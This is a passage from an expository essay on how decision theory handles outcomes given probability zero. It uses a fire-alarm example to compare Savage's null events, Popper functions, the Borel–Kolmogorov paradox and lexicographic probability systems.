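# Preferences and beliefs about outcomes an agent gives probability zero

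## What standard decision theory says about events of probability zero

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires. Its standard form, expected utility theory, values an option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An outcome of probability zero adds nothing to that average. This is usually harmless, but people do encounter events they had ruled out, and they sometimes plan for such events in advance. The standard theory treats all plans for an excluded event as equally good, and it has no rule for what to believe if the event happens. Philosophers and economists have developed several repairs, which differ in how they treat belief, value and choice.

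### Expected utility

Standard decision theory starts from preferences. Suppose a traveller would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. That ranking doesn't measure how far apart the three options are. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, explain the usual way to measure this, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method is to find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller finds exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps are not.

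A lottery comes with its probabilities attached. Most choices do not, and the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory for them in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state, in a definition by Kenneth Arrow that Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes, is a description of the world complete enough to settle what every action would lead to. An outcome is whatever the agent finally cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state: a walk without an umbrella yields misery if it rains and comfort if it stays dry. Write P(s) for the probability of state s and u(x) for the utility of outcome x. The expected utility of an act g is then

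U(g) = Σ P(s) · u(g(s)),

where the sum runs over all the states. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there is a single probability function, and a utility function fixed except for its zero and unit, such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. The probabilities come out of the preferences. So a probability of zero, too, has to show up somewhere in what the agent would choose.

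### The alarm

Take someone who works in a building with a fire alarm. There are three states: *n*, in which no alarm sounds; *f*, a false alarm; and *r*, an alarm with a real fire. The worker's model gives *n* probability 1. There are two plans for what to do if the alarm sounds, with these utilities:

| | *n* (no alarm) | *f* (false alarm) | *r* (real fire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
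| Leave | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The expected utility of Leave is 1·0 + 0·(−1) + 0·(−1) = 0, and that of Ignore is 1·0 + 0·0 + 0·(−10) = 0. The plans tie, and they would still tie if the −10 were −10,000,000.

When the alarm sounds, the worker needs q, the probability that the fire is real given the alarm. Leaving loses 1 for certain and ignoring the alarm loses 10q on average, so leaving is better when q is above one tenth. Conditional probability is usually defined by the ratio formula, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Here that gives P(*r*) / P(*f* or *r*), which is 0/0, so q is undefined. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, starts from the same two failures: an expected-utility agent is indifferent among all courses of action that differ only after a point it gives probability zero, and its beliefs on reaching that point are undefined.

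This problem does not arise when the probability is very small but positive. If the alarm has probability ε > 0, and q is the chance of a real fire given the alarm, then Leave is worth −ε and Ignore is worth −10qε. Leave is therefore better by ε(10q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above one tenth, however small ε is. A worker with q at one half strictly prefers Leave whether the alarm has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a trillion. If the chance is exactly zero, the two options are worth the same and q is undefined.

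### Null events

Savage had to identify the events that carry no weight from preferences alone. He first defined preference given an event. The lecture notes *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* express this definition by splicing acts. To compare acts g and h given an event E, we keep what each yields inside E and make the two agree everywhere else. The agent prefers g to h given E if it prefers the spliced version of g to the spliced version of h. The outcomes chosen outside E don't matter, because one of Savage's axioms, the Sure-Thing Principle, makes the ranking of two acts independent of what they yield in states where they coincide. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between every pair of acts given that event.

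The alarm is null in this sense, since any two plans that agree on *n* tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes null events as those the agent is certain will not occur. Siniscalchi's own theory allows for "implausible" events, which have prior probability zero but can still affect preferences between plans. Under Savage's axiom of State Neutrality, a better outcome stays better whatever state it occurs in, with an explicit exception for null events. Without the exception, the worker would have to prefer 0 to −10 in *r*, and *r* would no longer be null.

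It would be a mistake to treat such zeros as a slip that a careful agent avoids. Savage's last axiom implies that one can cut the set of states into finitely many pieces, each with a probability below any positive bound one cares to name. Every single state lies inside one of those pieces, whatever the bound, so its probability is below every positive number: it is zero. In any model that satisfies all the axioms, then, each individual state is null, although one of them is the true one. (The alarm example is too small to satisfy them. Strictly, *n*, *f* and *r* are events in some finer space.)

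Standard decision theory has the awkward consequence that an act can tie in expected utility with another act that dominates it, meaning one that is better in some states and worse in none. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a forum post that reports joint work with Jingni Yang, points this out. For example, suppose the worker has a third plan, to jump from the window if the alarm sounds, with utility 0 in *n* and −5 in *f* and *r*. This plan ties with walking down the stairs. A defender of the theory can answer that the loss has probability zero, so the agent does not expect to lose anything by choosing the plan. That answer seems right for a bet on one exact point of a continuum, but it is much less convincing for a plan about what to do when a fire alarm sounds.

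### No probability, or nothing at stake

Indifference between plans for the alarm has a second possible explanation, which is that the worker thinks an alarm quite likely and does not care what happens after it. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows that choices among acts cannot separate the two. The construction is short. Replace the worker's probabilities with 0.9 for *n* and 0.05 each for *f* and *r*. Replace the utility of an outcome x by u(x)/0.9 if it occurs in *n*, and by a constant 0 if it occurs in *f* or *r*. The expected utility of any act g becomes

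0.9 · u(g(*n*))/0.9 + 0.05 · 0 + 0.05 · 0 = u(g(*n*)),

exactly as before. The two workers rank every act alike. One is sure there will be no alarm, and the other gives it a chance of one in ten and is beyond caring.

So choices do not even determine which states have positive probability. Baccelli shows that the only limits are that a non-null state must have a probability above zero and a null state must have one below 1. Savage's uniqueness result holds only on the assumption that utility does not vary with the state, and no pattern of preference among acts can confirm that assumption. Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors had argued this earlier.

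In non-null states, this kind of rescaling preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so choices still reveal a good deal about what the agent wants there. Utilities in null states are wholly unidentified, since a worker who secretly wanted to be caught in a fire would make all the same choices beforehand. The −10 in the table therefore rests on the assumption that the worker's preferences in states with some probability carry over to a state with none.

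### Impossible, improbable to degree zero, and missing from the model

An event is logically impossible if it occurs in no state, such as an alarm sounding and staying silent at once. Every probability function gives such an event probability zero, but an event with probability zero can still be possible. If a number is drawn at random from between 0 and 1, for example, each exact number has probability zero, yet one of them is drawn. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014), a reworking of Savage's axioms, explicitly allows events other than the empty one to be null. Some philosophers want to require that every possible event have probability greater than zero, a condition they call regularity.

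An event may also be missing from the model altogether. Suppose the worker has never conceived of fire alarms, and the model contains only *n*. Leave and Ignore are then a single act, which yields 0 in *n*, whereas in the three-state model they are two acts of equal value. Li (2008) notes in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* that a person can bet on an event of probability zero (though a rational person never will) but cannot bet on an event they are unaware of. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, whereas an event and its negation cannot both have probability zero, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

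Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, defines an agent as unaware of an event when the event and its negation are both null. With a single set of states, this would make the agent indifferent among all options. Schipper therefore uses a family of state spaces, some of which can express more events than others, so an event may be true, false, or inexpressible.

Being unaware of an event and giving it probability zero can be almost impossible to tell apart at any one moment. In Li's example, an urn holds red, black and white balls, and Alex is unaware of the red ones. Alex will readily bet that the ball is black or white, and so will someone who has thought about red balls and given them probability zero. The two people differ in how their beliefs can change.

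### Why a zero stays a zero

The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation, under which an agent that learns E replaces each P(A) with P(A given E). Suppose P(A) = 0 and P(E) is positive. The event "A and E" is part of A, so its probability is also zero, and the ratio formula gives 0/P(E) = 0. The same holds for every later update on evidence with positive probability. If the worker gives a real fire probability zero and learns only by conditionalisation, no report about faulty wiring can raise that probability, so long as the report itself had positive probability beforehand. If the report had probability zero, the formula gives 0/0, so the rule doesn't determine a new probability.

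Merely asking the worker "what if there is a fire?" should not change the worker's zero probability either. But the same question can greatly change the beliefs of someone who had never thought of fires. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) models a principal who designs contracts for an agent and has conceived of only two levels of cost the agent might have. The agent can reveal that a third, higher level exists. After that, the model allows the principal only beliefs that give the third level positive probability. Conditionalising the old beliefs could not produce this, because they were not about the third level.

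The model also assumes that if the two familiar levels both keep positive probability, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. Li's urn suggests that this can fail. Suppose Alex thought black and white equally likely, then learns of the red balls and realises that he had been unable to tell red from black. He should now give white a probability of one half and divide the other half between black and red, which makes black less likely than white.

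Treating unawareness as a belief of probability zero needs no new machinery. Li grants that one can always build such a model, by giving the enlarged set of possibilities prior probability zero and letting the agent "learn" that the truth lies there. But the agent's beliefs before and after are then unrelated, so the model places no restriction on what the agent comes to think. Quiggin (2016), in *Dynamic awareness and zero probability beliefs*, also finds that if agents are unaware only of events with zero or vanishing probability, their awareness can change only after one of those events has happened, and never because of, say, a colleague's warning.

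### Jeffrey's theory: no value at all

Savage's worker at least has an attitude to the two plans, namely indifference. In the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), there is not even that. Jeffrey dropped the division between states, acts and outcomes and let the agent have beliefs and preferences about propositions of every kind, including "I leave the building". The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is given p:

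Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ given p).

Let p be "the alarm sounds and I ignore it". p can be true with a false alarm, which has value 0, or with a real fire, which has value −10. The value of p is the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each case given p. But p has probability zero, so each weight is 0/0 and the average is undefined. Jeffrey accepted this result, and his preference ordering covers only propositions with positive probability.

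Nor does it help to assign p a value by decree. A reader's comment beneath the online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* restates Jeffrey's theory as an axiom about pairs of propositions. If X and Y cannot both be true and at least one has positive probability, then

Des(X or Y) = [P(X)·Des(X) + P(Y)·Des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

With P(Y) = 0, the right-hand side reduces to Des(X) whatever number one writes in for Des(Y). Every candidate value fits equally well.

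### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theory has wider coverage, but his theorem needs the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, a requirement the philosopher John Broome named the Rectangular Field Assumption. Many of these functions are nonsense. If "injured in a fire" is an outcome, there must be an act that yields it in *n*, where there is no fire, and another that yields it in every state. This problem is separate from null events, because state *n* is certain and only its pairing with that outcome is impossible.

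Describing outcomes more vaguely would remove some of the nonsensical acts, but it would conflict with State Neutrality, which requires that an outcome's value not depend on the state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. To satisfy the axiom, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", but the theorem then requires an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold.

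Savage's theorem relies on these acts. To find out which of two events an agent thinks is more likely, Savage has the agent choose between a prize if the first event occurs and the same prize if the second occurs, so the prize must be available in both events. To rank two outcomes, he compares an act that yields one outcome in every state with an act that yields the other in every state.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers, including James Joyce, regard nonsensical acts as the main problem with Savage's result. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* generalizes this complaint into a requirement of "austerity", under which a model should contain only events the agent thinks possible. Its example is an act that makes a coin flip decide whether there is a nuclear attack. It also cites the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who thought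 it unreasonable to demand that people have preferences about things they feel cannot occur.

James Dreier argued in 1996 that the issue matters less than it seems. His argument has some force if a preference is a judgement rather than a disposition to choose, since people do compare situations they know to be impossible. Others have tried to use fewer acts that yield the same outcome in every state. Richard Bradley obtained a similar theorem in 2007 by giving the set of options more structure. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) recovers essentially Savage's result from just two such acts, which is far easier to accept than assuming one for every outcome.

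The essay on subjective naturalism favors switching to the framework of Jeffrey and Bolker, which never needs the nonsensical acts. A well-known drawback is that preferences no longer determine a unique probability function, and two functions that fit the same preferences may even disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Joyce thinks this is acceptable, because reasonable conditions on preference should not determine so much.

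The other problem is that austerity, as the essay formalises it, removes everything of probability zero from the model, including the fire alarm as well as the coin that controls a nuclear attack. The worker has good grounds for refusing to rank absurd acts, but not for refusing to think about what to do when the alarm rings. To keep the alarm in the model, with a definite belief about whether the fire is real, we have to get that conditional probability from somewhere other than the ratio formula.

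## Popper functions: conditional probability as the basic notion

In 1955 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed a theory of probability that takes the probability of A given B as basic, for every pair of propositions A and B, instead of defining it by the ratio formula. The plain probability of A is its probability given a tautology, such as "the alarm sounds or it doesn't". Because the theory doesn't require dividing by P(B), the probability of A given B can have a definite value even when P(B) is zero.

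### The axioms

A Popper function assigns a real number P(A given B) to every pair of propositions. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Popper Functions* has six conditions:

1. For at least one pair D and E, P(D given E) is not 1.
2. P(A given A) = 1.
3. P(A given C and B) = P(A given B and C).
4. P(B and A given C) = P(A and B given C).
5. For each B, either P(A given B) + P(not-A given B) = 1 for every A, or P(C given B) = 1 for every C.
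6. P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) · P(B given C).

The first condition excludes the function that assigns probability 1 to everything given everything. The third and fourth make the order of conjuncts irrelevant. The sixth, the most important, becomes P(A and B) = P(A given B) · P(B) when C is a tautology. If P(B) is positive, we can divide by it and recover the ratio formula. If P(B) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = P(A given B) · 0, which holds for any value of P(A given B).

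The fifth condition allows for a proposition A such that everything has probability 1 given A, even not-A. Bas van Fraassen called such propositions abnormal. Contradictions are always abnormal, which fits the logical rule that anything follows from a contradiction. An abnormal proposition has probability zero given any normal one. But a normal proposition can also have probability zero, and the probabilities given it still follow the usual rules and add up to 1. The proposition about the alarm should be of this kind.

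### A Popper function for the alarm

Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* describes a simple method, due to John Kemeny, for building Popper functions when there are finitely many states. The method uses an ordered list of probability distributions in which each state has positive probability in at most one distribution. To find P(A given B), we apply the ratio formula to the first distribution that gives B positive probability. If no distribution does, B is abnormal. Every Popper function on a finite set of states can be built this way.

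Suppose the worker thinks that three alarms in four would be false. Two distributions are enough:

| | *n* (no alarm) | *f* (false alarm) | *r* (real fire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The plain probabilities come from the first row, so *n* still has probability 1. The alarm is the event "*f* or *r*", which has probability zero in the first row and 1 in the second. The second row therefore applies, so P(*f* given alarm) = 3/4 and P(*r* given alarm) = 1/4.

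The expected utility of an act g given an event B replaces each state's probability with its probability given B:

U(g given B) = Σ P(s given B) · u(g(s)).

Given the alarm, Ignore is worth 3/4 · 0 + 1/4 · (−10) = −2.5. Leave is worth 3/4 · (−1) + 1/4 · (−1) = −1. The worker who hears the alarm should leave, because the chance of a real fire is above one tenth.

### The case for taking conditional probability as basic

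Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula is an attempt to analyse what people already meant by conditional probability, rather than a definition of it, so it can be wrong. People talked about how likely one thing is given another long before anyone wrote down the ratio. Suppose you roll a die and learn that it landed odd, so "even" now has probability zero for you. Hájek holds that the probability of "even" given "even" is still 1, as it is for any possible proposition given itself, but the ratio formula leaves it undefined.

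Hájek's Four Horn theorem limits how far we can avoid such cases by never giving a possible event probability zero. It applies to spaces with uncountably many possibilities, meaning too many to put in a list, even an infinite one. Under any assignment of probabilities over such a space, uncountably many propositions have a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague (a range of values instead of one), or have no probability at all.

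The proof is mostly counting. Suppose someone throws an infinitely fine dart at the line from 0 to 1. For each point, there is a proposition that the dart lands exactly there, and no two of these propositions can be true together. At most two of them can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and in general at most n can have 1/n or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive real number is at least 1/n for some n, so we could list all the points with positive real probability, one finite batch after another. Any such list leaves out uncountably many points, and each of those has probability zero, an infinitesimal probability or no defined probability.

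Vagueness about one proposition similarly leads to vagueness about others. Hájek represents a vague opinion by a set of probability functions. If two of them disagree about D but agree about some A that excludes D, they must also disagree about "D or A". He shows that vagueness about one proposition in an uncountable collection always implies vagueness about uncountably many.

He then gives examples in which the conditional probability is clear although the ratio is not. The probability that this fair coin lands heads, given that I toss it, is 1/2, and you can know that without assigning any probability to my tossing it. Even if you have only a vague opinion about whether the Democrats will win an election, the probability that the coin lands heads given that they win is still 1/2. Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the more basic notion. We can always recover unconditional probabilities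 from conditional ones by conditioning on a necessary truth, but we cannot always recover conditional probabilities from unconditional ones. The ratio formula still holds as a constraint when both of its terms are sharp and the denominator is positive.

The theorem by itself has little bearing on the fire alarm example. The example has only three states, and all of them can easily be given positive probability, so the worker doesn't have to assign zero to any of them. Hájek's argument about the die is the relevant one, because it also concerns an event that someone has excluded from a short list of possibilities.

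### Conditions that someone has ruled out

Easwaran rejects that argument. He accepts that we can condition on some propositions of probability zero, such as a dart landing at an exact point, since nobody has ruled them out. But he argues that someone who has learned that the die landed odd has no use for probabilities given that it landed even, because one cannot update on a hypothesis one has completely eliminated. He compares this with the sentence "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". We understand the sentence because we allow that we may be wrong about Oswald. If we imagine being unable to be wrong, it becomes hard to say what the sentence means. We can take back something we have learned, but Easwaran counts that as belief revision, a separate process.

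So it matters what the worker's probability of zero means. If the worker has ruled out an alarm in Easwaran's strong sense, there is no fact about how likely a fire is given an alarm. But people do hear alarms they were sure would not sound. Even if we call the next step revision, the revised beliefs must include some probability that there is a fire.

Easwaran is right that Popper functions are a poor tool for repeated revision. Suppose the worker conditionalises on the alarm and then learns that there was no alarm, only a ringing in the ears. The combined evidence is a contradiction, which is abnormal, so every proposition now has probability 1. The original Popper function still contains sensible probabilities given *n*, and the worker could return to them by removing the alarm from the evidence, but conditionalisation has no step for removing evidence.

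The infinite cases are open to doubt as well. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, thinks that probabilities given null propositions are mostly "more trouble than they are worth". If the dart landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, it seems obvious that each has probability 1/2, since no part of the line is more likely to be hit than any other of the same length. But we can also describe the throw by the square root of the dart's position, which turns the two candidates into 1/2 and about 0.87. The square root has density 2y at y, so it is about 1.7 times as likely to fall in a tiny interval around 0.87 as in one of the same width around 1/2. That suggests the second candidate is more probable. Anyone who trusts both intuitions therefore gets two answers to the same question.

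We could decide that the two points are equally probable under every description. Myrvold argues that this would be our own decision, since the description of the throw does not determine whether they are.

Myrvold allows some exceptions. In an example from Thomas Bayes, someone throws a ball onto a square table of side 1, and it comes to rest at a distance x from the left edge. A second ball then has probability x of landing further left. Each exact value of x has probability zero, but the way the balls are thrown makes this conditional probability clear. Even here, he shows, conditions of positive probability are enough to describe everything that matters about the process. He adds that a real experiment has only finitely many distinguishable outcomes.

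This answer works well for the dart, but I doubt it helps with the alarm. The worker distinguishes only two outcomes, an alarm and no alarm, and one of them has probability zero. If we leave the conditional probability undefined, the worker has no view about whether to go.

### The great circle

The best-known warning about conditioning on events of probability zero is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose a point is chosen on a perfect sphere, with latitude and longitude like the Earth's, so that equal areas have equal probabilities. Given that the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles, how probable is it that the point is closer to the equator than to either pole?

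Half of the circle's length lies within 45 degrees of the equator, so 1/2 is a natural answer. But much more than half of the sphere's surface lies within 45 degrees of the equator. With φ for latitude, the share is

½ ∫ cos φ dφ, from −45° to 45°, = sin 45° = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

Every point lies on some circle through the poles, and these circles are all alike. If the probability were 1/2 given each circle, it should be 1/2 overall, but it is 0.707.

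The two answers come from approximating the circle with two kinds of thin strip. A strip between two neighbouring lines of longitude is wide at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so about 71 per cent of its area is near the equator. A strip of constant width around the same great circle has half of its area there. Both kinds of strip shrink to the same circle, which has zero area, so we can't choose between the answers by measuring the circle's own area.

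Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms, responded by making conditional probability depend also on a partition, the set of exclusive alternatives from which the condition comes. The answer is 0.707 if the Greenwich circle is one of the circles through the poles, and 1/2 if it is one of a family of parallel circles, like lines of latitude around a different axis. Within each partition, averaging the conditional probabilities gives back the unconditional probabilities.

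Easwaran favours this approach partly because, without it, someone can know in advance that learning something will raise the probability of a claim, whatever they learn. A two-place conditional probability, like Popper's, allows this in some infinite cases. Suppose a lottery over all the natural numbers gives each number the same chance, so that an even number has probability 1/2. The numbers can be sorted into groups of three, each with one odd number and two even ones: {1, 0, 2}, {3, 4, 6}, {5, 8, 10} and so on. Given any group, the probability of an even number is 2/3. Someone about to learn which group contains the winner would therefore know that the probability of "even" will rise from 1/2 to 2/3, whichever group it is.

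Easwaran also argues that real evidence always comes from a partition. In one example, two of three prisoners will be executed. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard names prisoner 1, and prisoner 3 concludes that his chance of survival has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. He mistakenly conditions on "prisoner 1 will die" instead of "the guard named prisoner 1". If the guard picks a name at random when both of the others will die, prisoner 3's chance is still 1/3.

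Myrvold is not persuaded. The great circle is the same set of points whichever family we put it in, so the probability given that set should not depend on how we describe it. He points out that Kolmogorov himself called conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero "inadmissible".

Kolmogorov's method does nothing for the worker in any case. The partition is "alarm" and "no alarm", and the averaging requirement is

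P(*r*) = P(*r* given *n*) · 1 + P(*r* given alarm) · 0.

This holds for every value of P(*r* given alarm). In general, Easwaran explains, we can change the conditional probabilities however we like on any part of the partition whose total probability is zero. On the sphere, we can get a single answer for each partition by requiring the probabilities to change smoothly from one circle to the next. An alarm has no neighbouring events, so we can't use this requirement to determine P(*r* given alarm).

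### Nothing ties the two parts together

Popper's axioms let the worker assign the value 1/4 but give no reason to choose it. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows how much freedom the axioms leave. For any two Popper functions P and Q on the same propositions, there is a third Popper function R that agrees with P given every condition to which P assigns positive probability, and with Q given every other condition.

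This is because the sixth axiom is the only one that links different conditions. It could fail only where it links a condition of positive probability to one of probability zero, and there it multiplies the value taken from Q by zero.

Suppose a second worker agrees with the first about everything of positive probability, but thinks that only one alarm in a hundred would be real. For this worker, Ignore is worth −0.1 given the alarm and Leave is still worth −1, so the worker stays at the desk. The first worker could adopt the second's beliefs about alarms without changing any other belief. Beforehand, the two would accept the same bets. Even a bet that is called off unless the alarm sounds would not reveal their disagreement, because each expects it to be called off and is indifferent to it at any price.

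Pruss calls this a problem, and it is a serious one for anyone who hoped that ordinary beliefs would determine what to think after a surprise. The axioms still require the probabilities of *f* and *r* given the alarm to add up to 1, and probabilities given more specific null conditions, such as "the alarm sounds and the wiring is faulty", to fit with them. The worker may also have good reasons for 1/4, such as a record of alarms in similar buildings. But connecting that record to this alarm requires a further principle about evidence, which the axioms do not supply.

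### When symmetry leaves nothing

Symmetry is too strong a requirement in some infinite cases, although it looks like a promising further principle. Under this principle, two possibilities are equally probable, even given a null condition, if nothing distinguishes them. Pruss (2015), in *Popper Functions, Uniform Distributions and Infinite Sequences of Heads*, considers Popper functions on a two-dimensional space that stay the same when the space is moved or rotated. If every countable set of points is available as a condition, then every finite set is abnormal, so that everything has probability 1 given, for example, that the point is one of two. Popper functions were meant to give sensible answers in such cases. Pruss also proves that no Popper function that respects every reflection of the sequence can model independent coin tosses that run infinitely in both directions.

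Myrvold discusses a related clash that Cian Dorr found. A fair coin is tossed once a day, with no first or last day. Let "past" be the proposition that it landed heads on every past day, and "future" the proposition that it will land heads on every future day. Both have probability zero. Suppose that, given that at least one of them is true, "past" has a positive probability a and "future" a positive probability b. Let h be the probability of heads today given "past", and k the probability of heads today given "future".

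The probabilities of "past" and of "heads today and future" are then in the ratio a to kb. Move both propositions forward by one day. The first becomes "heads today and past" and the second becomes "future", and their ratio is ha to b. If no day is special, the two ratios must be equal:

a / (kb) = ha / b, and therefore hk = 1.

Neither h nor k can be more than 1, so both are exactly 1. This means an endless run of heads in the past would make heads today certain. But the tosses are independent, which should make h and k equal to 1/2. Dorr keeps the symmetry between days and gives up independence. Myrvold would rather keep both and leave these probabilities undefined.

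These results don't affect the alarm example, because it has only three states and no symmetries to respect. They are a problem for Hájek's infinite examples, because the "obvious" answers there came from symmetry.

### Adding value

Harper, in *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals*, studied how an agent can take back something it has accepted, meaning something it gives probability 1. For Harper, the probabilities given the alarm are the beliefs the worker should have after coming to accept the alarm and changing as little else as possible. In particular, the worker should not give up anything already accepted unless the new information requires it.

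Harper adapts a proof by Robert Stalnaker to show that conditional beliefs of this kind must form a Popper function. The proof assumes the rule about minimal change and also that the agent's beliefs under each supposition would never lead it to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Harper therefore distinguishes two grades of certainty. The worker's certainty that no alarm will sound is of the weaker grade, because the worker could come to believe otherwise. Propositions held with the stronger grade have probability 1 even given their own negation, and nothing would count as evidence against them. Harper regards these propositions as part of the agent's conceptual framework.

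Harper assumes that anyone who can conceive of evidence for a proposition can also make hypothetical choices on the supposition that it is true. Expected utilities then exist given every normal condition. This assumption is reasonable for fire alarms, but it has to be added because a Popper function contains no utilities, including the −10 for being caught in a fire. Harper also uses Popper functions to interpret David Lewis's theory of counterfactual conditionals, although a note to the paper reports that Stalnaker had found serious difficulties with one of its constructions.

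Supposing counterfactually that something had happened is different from learning that it did. If we learned that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, we would conclude that someone else did, but if we imagine Oswald holding his fire, we need not think that anyone else would have shot. Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about, so it relies on counterfactual supposition. As Easwaran describes James Joyce's version, it replaces the probability of a state given an act with something like the probability that the state would hold if the agent performed the act. Joyce uses Popper functions for supposition that works like learning, so that an agent can consider what to believe given an act that has probability zero. In the alarm case, the two kinds of supposition agree about leaving and staying, because neither act affects whether there is a fire.

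Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, treats conditional plans, such as "if the alarm sounds, I leave", as objects of preference. This seems to be what the worker has to evaluate. The value of "if B, then A" is the desirability of A given B, multiplied by the probability of B. Bradley leaves the desirability of A given B undefined when B has probability zero. We could define it using the Popper function above, which makes leaving better than ignoring by 1.5 given the alarm, but the formula would then multiply this difference by zero, and the two conditional plans would tie again.

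### Preference before the alarm

The same happens with ordinary expected utility, because a plan's value beforehand depends on the unconditional probabilities, which are still 1, 0 and 0. The worker can therefore be indifferent between Leave and Ignore at nine o'clock and clearly prefer Leave at ten, when the alarm sounds, without violating any of Popper's axioms.

This does no harm if the worker can wait until ten to decide. But suppose a colleague asks at nine to borrow the only key to the fire exit for the day. Lending it commits the worker to staying if the alarm sounds. The worker has no reason to refuse at nine, but will badly want the key back at ten if the alarm sounds.

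The worker could adopt an extra rule of breaking ties between plans by choosing the one that is better given the alarm. Popper's axioms neither require nor forbid this rule, because they are about belief, not preference. With the rule, the worker keeps the key. But the preference for keeping it would be very weak. If the colleague offered a penny for the key, the plans would no longer tie, and the worker would hand it over.

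## Lexicographic probability: ranked distributions that break ties

Lexicographic probability makes this kind of tie-breaking part of the agent's preferences. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) define a lexicographic probability system as an ordered list of probability distributions p₁, p₂ and so on over the same finite set of states. The agent has a single utility function and first compares two acts by their expected utilities under p₁. If these differ, the agent prefers the act with the higher one. If they are equal, the agent compares the acts under p₂, and so on down the list. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

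The two distributions behind the worker's Popper function will do for the alarm. Over the states *n*, *f* and *r*, let p₁ = (1, 0, 0) and p₂ = (0, 3/4, 1/4). The expected utilities are:

| | Under p₁ | Under p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | −1 |
| Ignore | 0 | −2.5 |
| Jump from the window | 0 | −5 |

Leave scores (0, −1) and Ignore scores (0, −2.5). The first entries tie, so the worker compares the second entries and prefers Leave. The worker already has this preference at nine o'clock, and so refuses to lend the key to the fire exit.

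This also connects the worker's beliefs about alarms to choices made in advance, which Popper's axioms did not do. Take the second worker from before, who thinks that only one alarm in a hundred would be real. That worker's second distribution is (0, 0.99, 0.01), so Ignore scores (0, −0.1), and the second worker lends the key. The two workers also disagree about a bet on a real fire that is called off unless the alarm sounds. Measured in utility, the first worker will stake up to a quarter of the prize and the second up to a hundredth. (Reading these stakes as probabilities still depends on the assumption that utility doesn't vary with the state, as Baccelli's argument showed for ordinary expected utility.)

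### A weaker continuity axiom

Blume and colleagues use Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's version of expected utility theory, in which an act assigns to each state a lottery with known chances. This lets us mix acts. An even mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a 50 per cent chance of the first act's lottery and a 50 per cent chance of the second's.

The Archimedean axiom, also called continuity, is the axiom that has to change. Suppose an agent prefers x to y and y to z. The axiom requires a mixture of x and z to be worse than y if the chance of x is small enough, and better than y if that chance is large enough.

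The worker violates this. Let y be Leave, let z be Ignore, and let x be Ignore plus a small payment on quiet days, worth 0.01 in *n*. Then x scores (0.01, −2.5), which beats Leave on the first entry. A mixture that gives x with probability α and z otherwise scores (0.01α, −2.5). This beats Leave for every α above zero, so the worker would give up the escape plan for even a one-in-a-billion chance of the payment.

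Blume and colleagues keep the other axioms but require continuity only within each state. They prove that preferences satisfy these weaker axioms exactly when some utility function and some lexicographic probability system represent them. The system needs at most as many distributions as there are states. The utility function is fixed except for its zero and unit, and p₁ is unique. The later distributions are a little less determined, because mixing in some of an earlier distribution doesn't change any preference. For example, replacing the worker's p₂ with (1/2, 3/8, 1/8) leaves every preference the same, since p₂ is used only to compare acts that have already tied in *n*.

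The theorem keeps the axiom that the agent can compare any two acts, which is demanding when the agent has ruled out several events. Suppose the worker is also certain that the building will not flood. To choose between a plan that helps in a fire and one that helps in a flood, the worker needs a view about which excluded event is more likely. Siniscalchi lets an agent leave such comparisons open, and counts this as one of the main differences between his theory and the lexicographic one.

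### Conditional beliefs and dominated acts

An event can have probability zero under p₁ and still affect choices. An event is null in Savage's sense only if every distribution on the list gives it probability zero.

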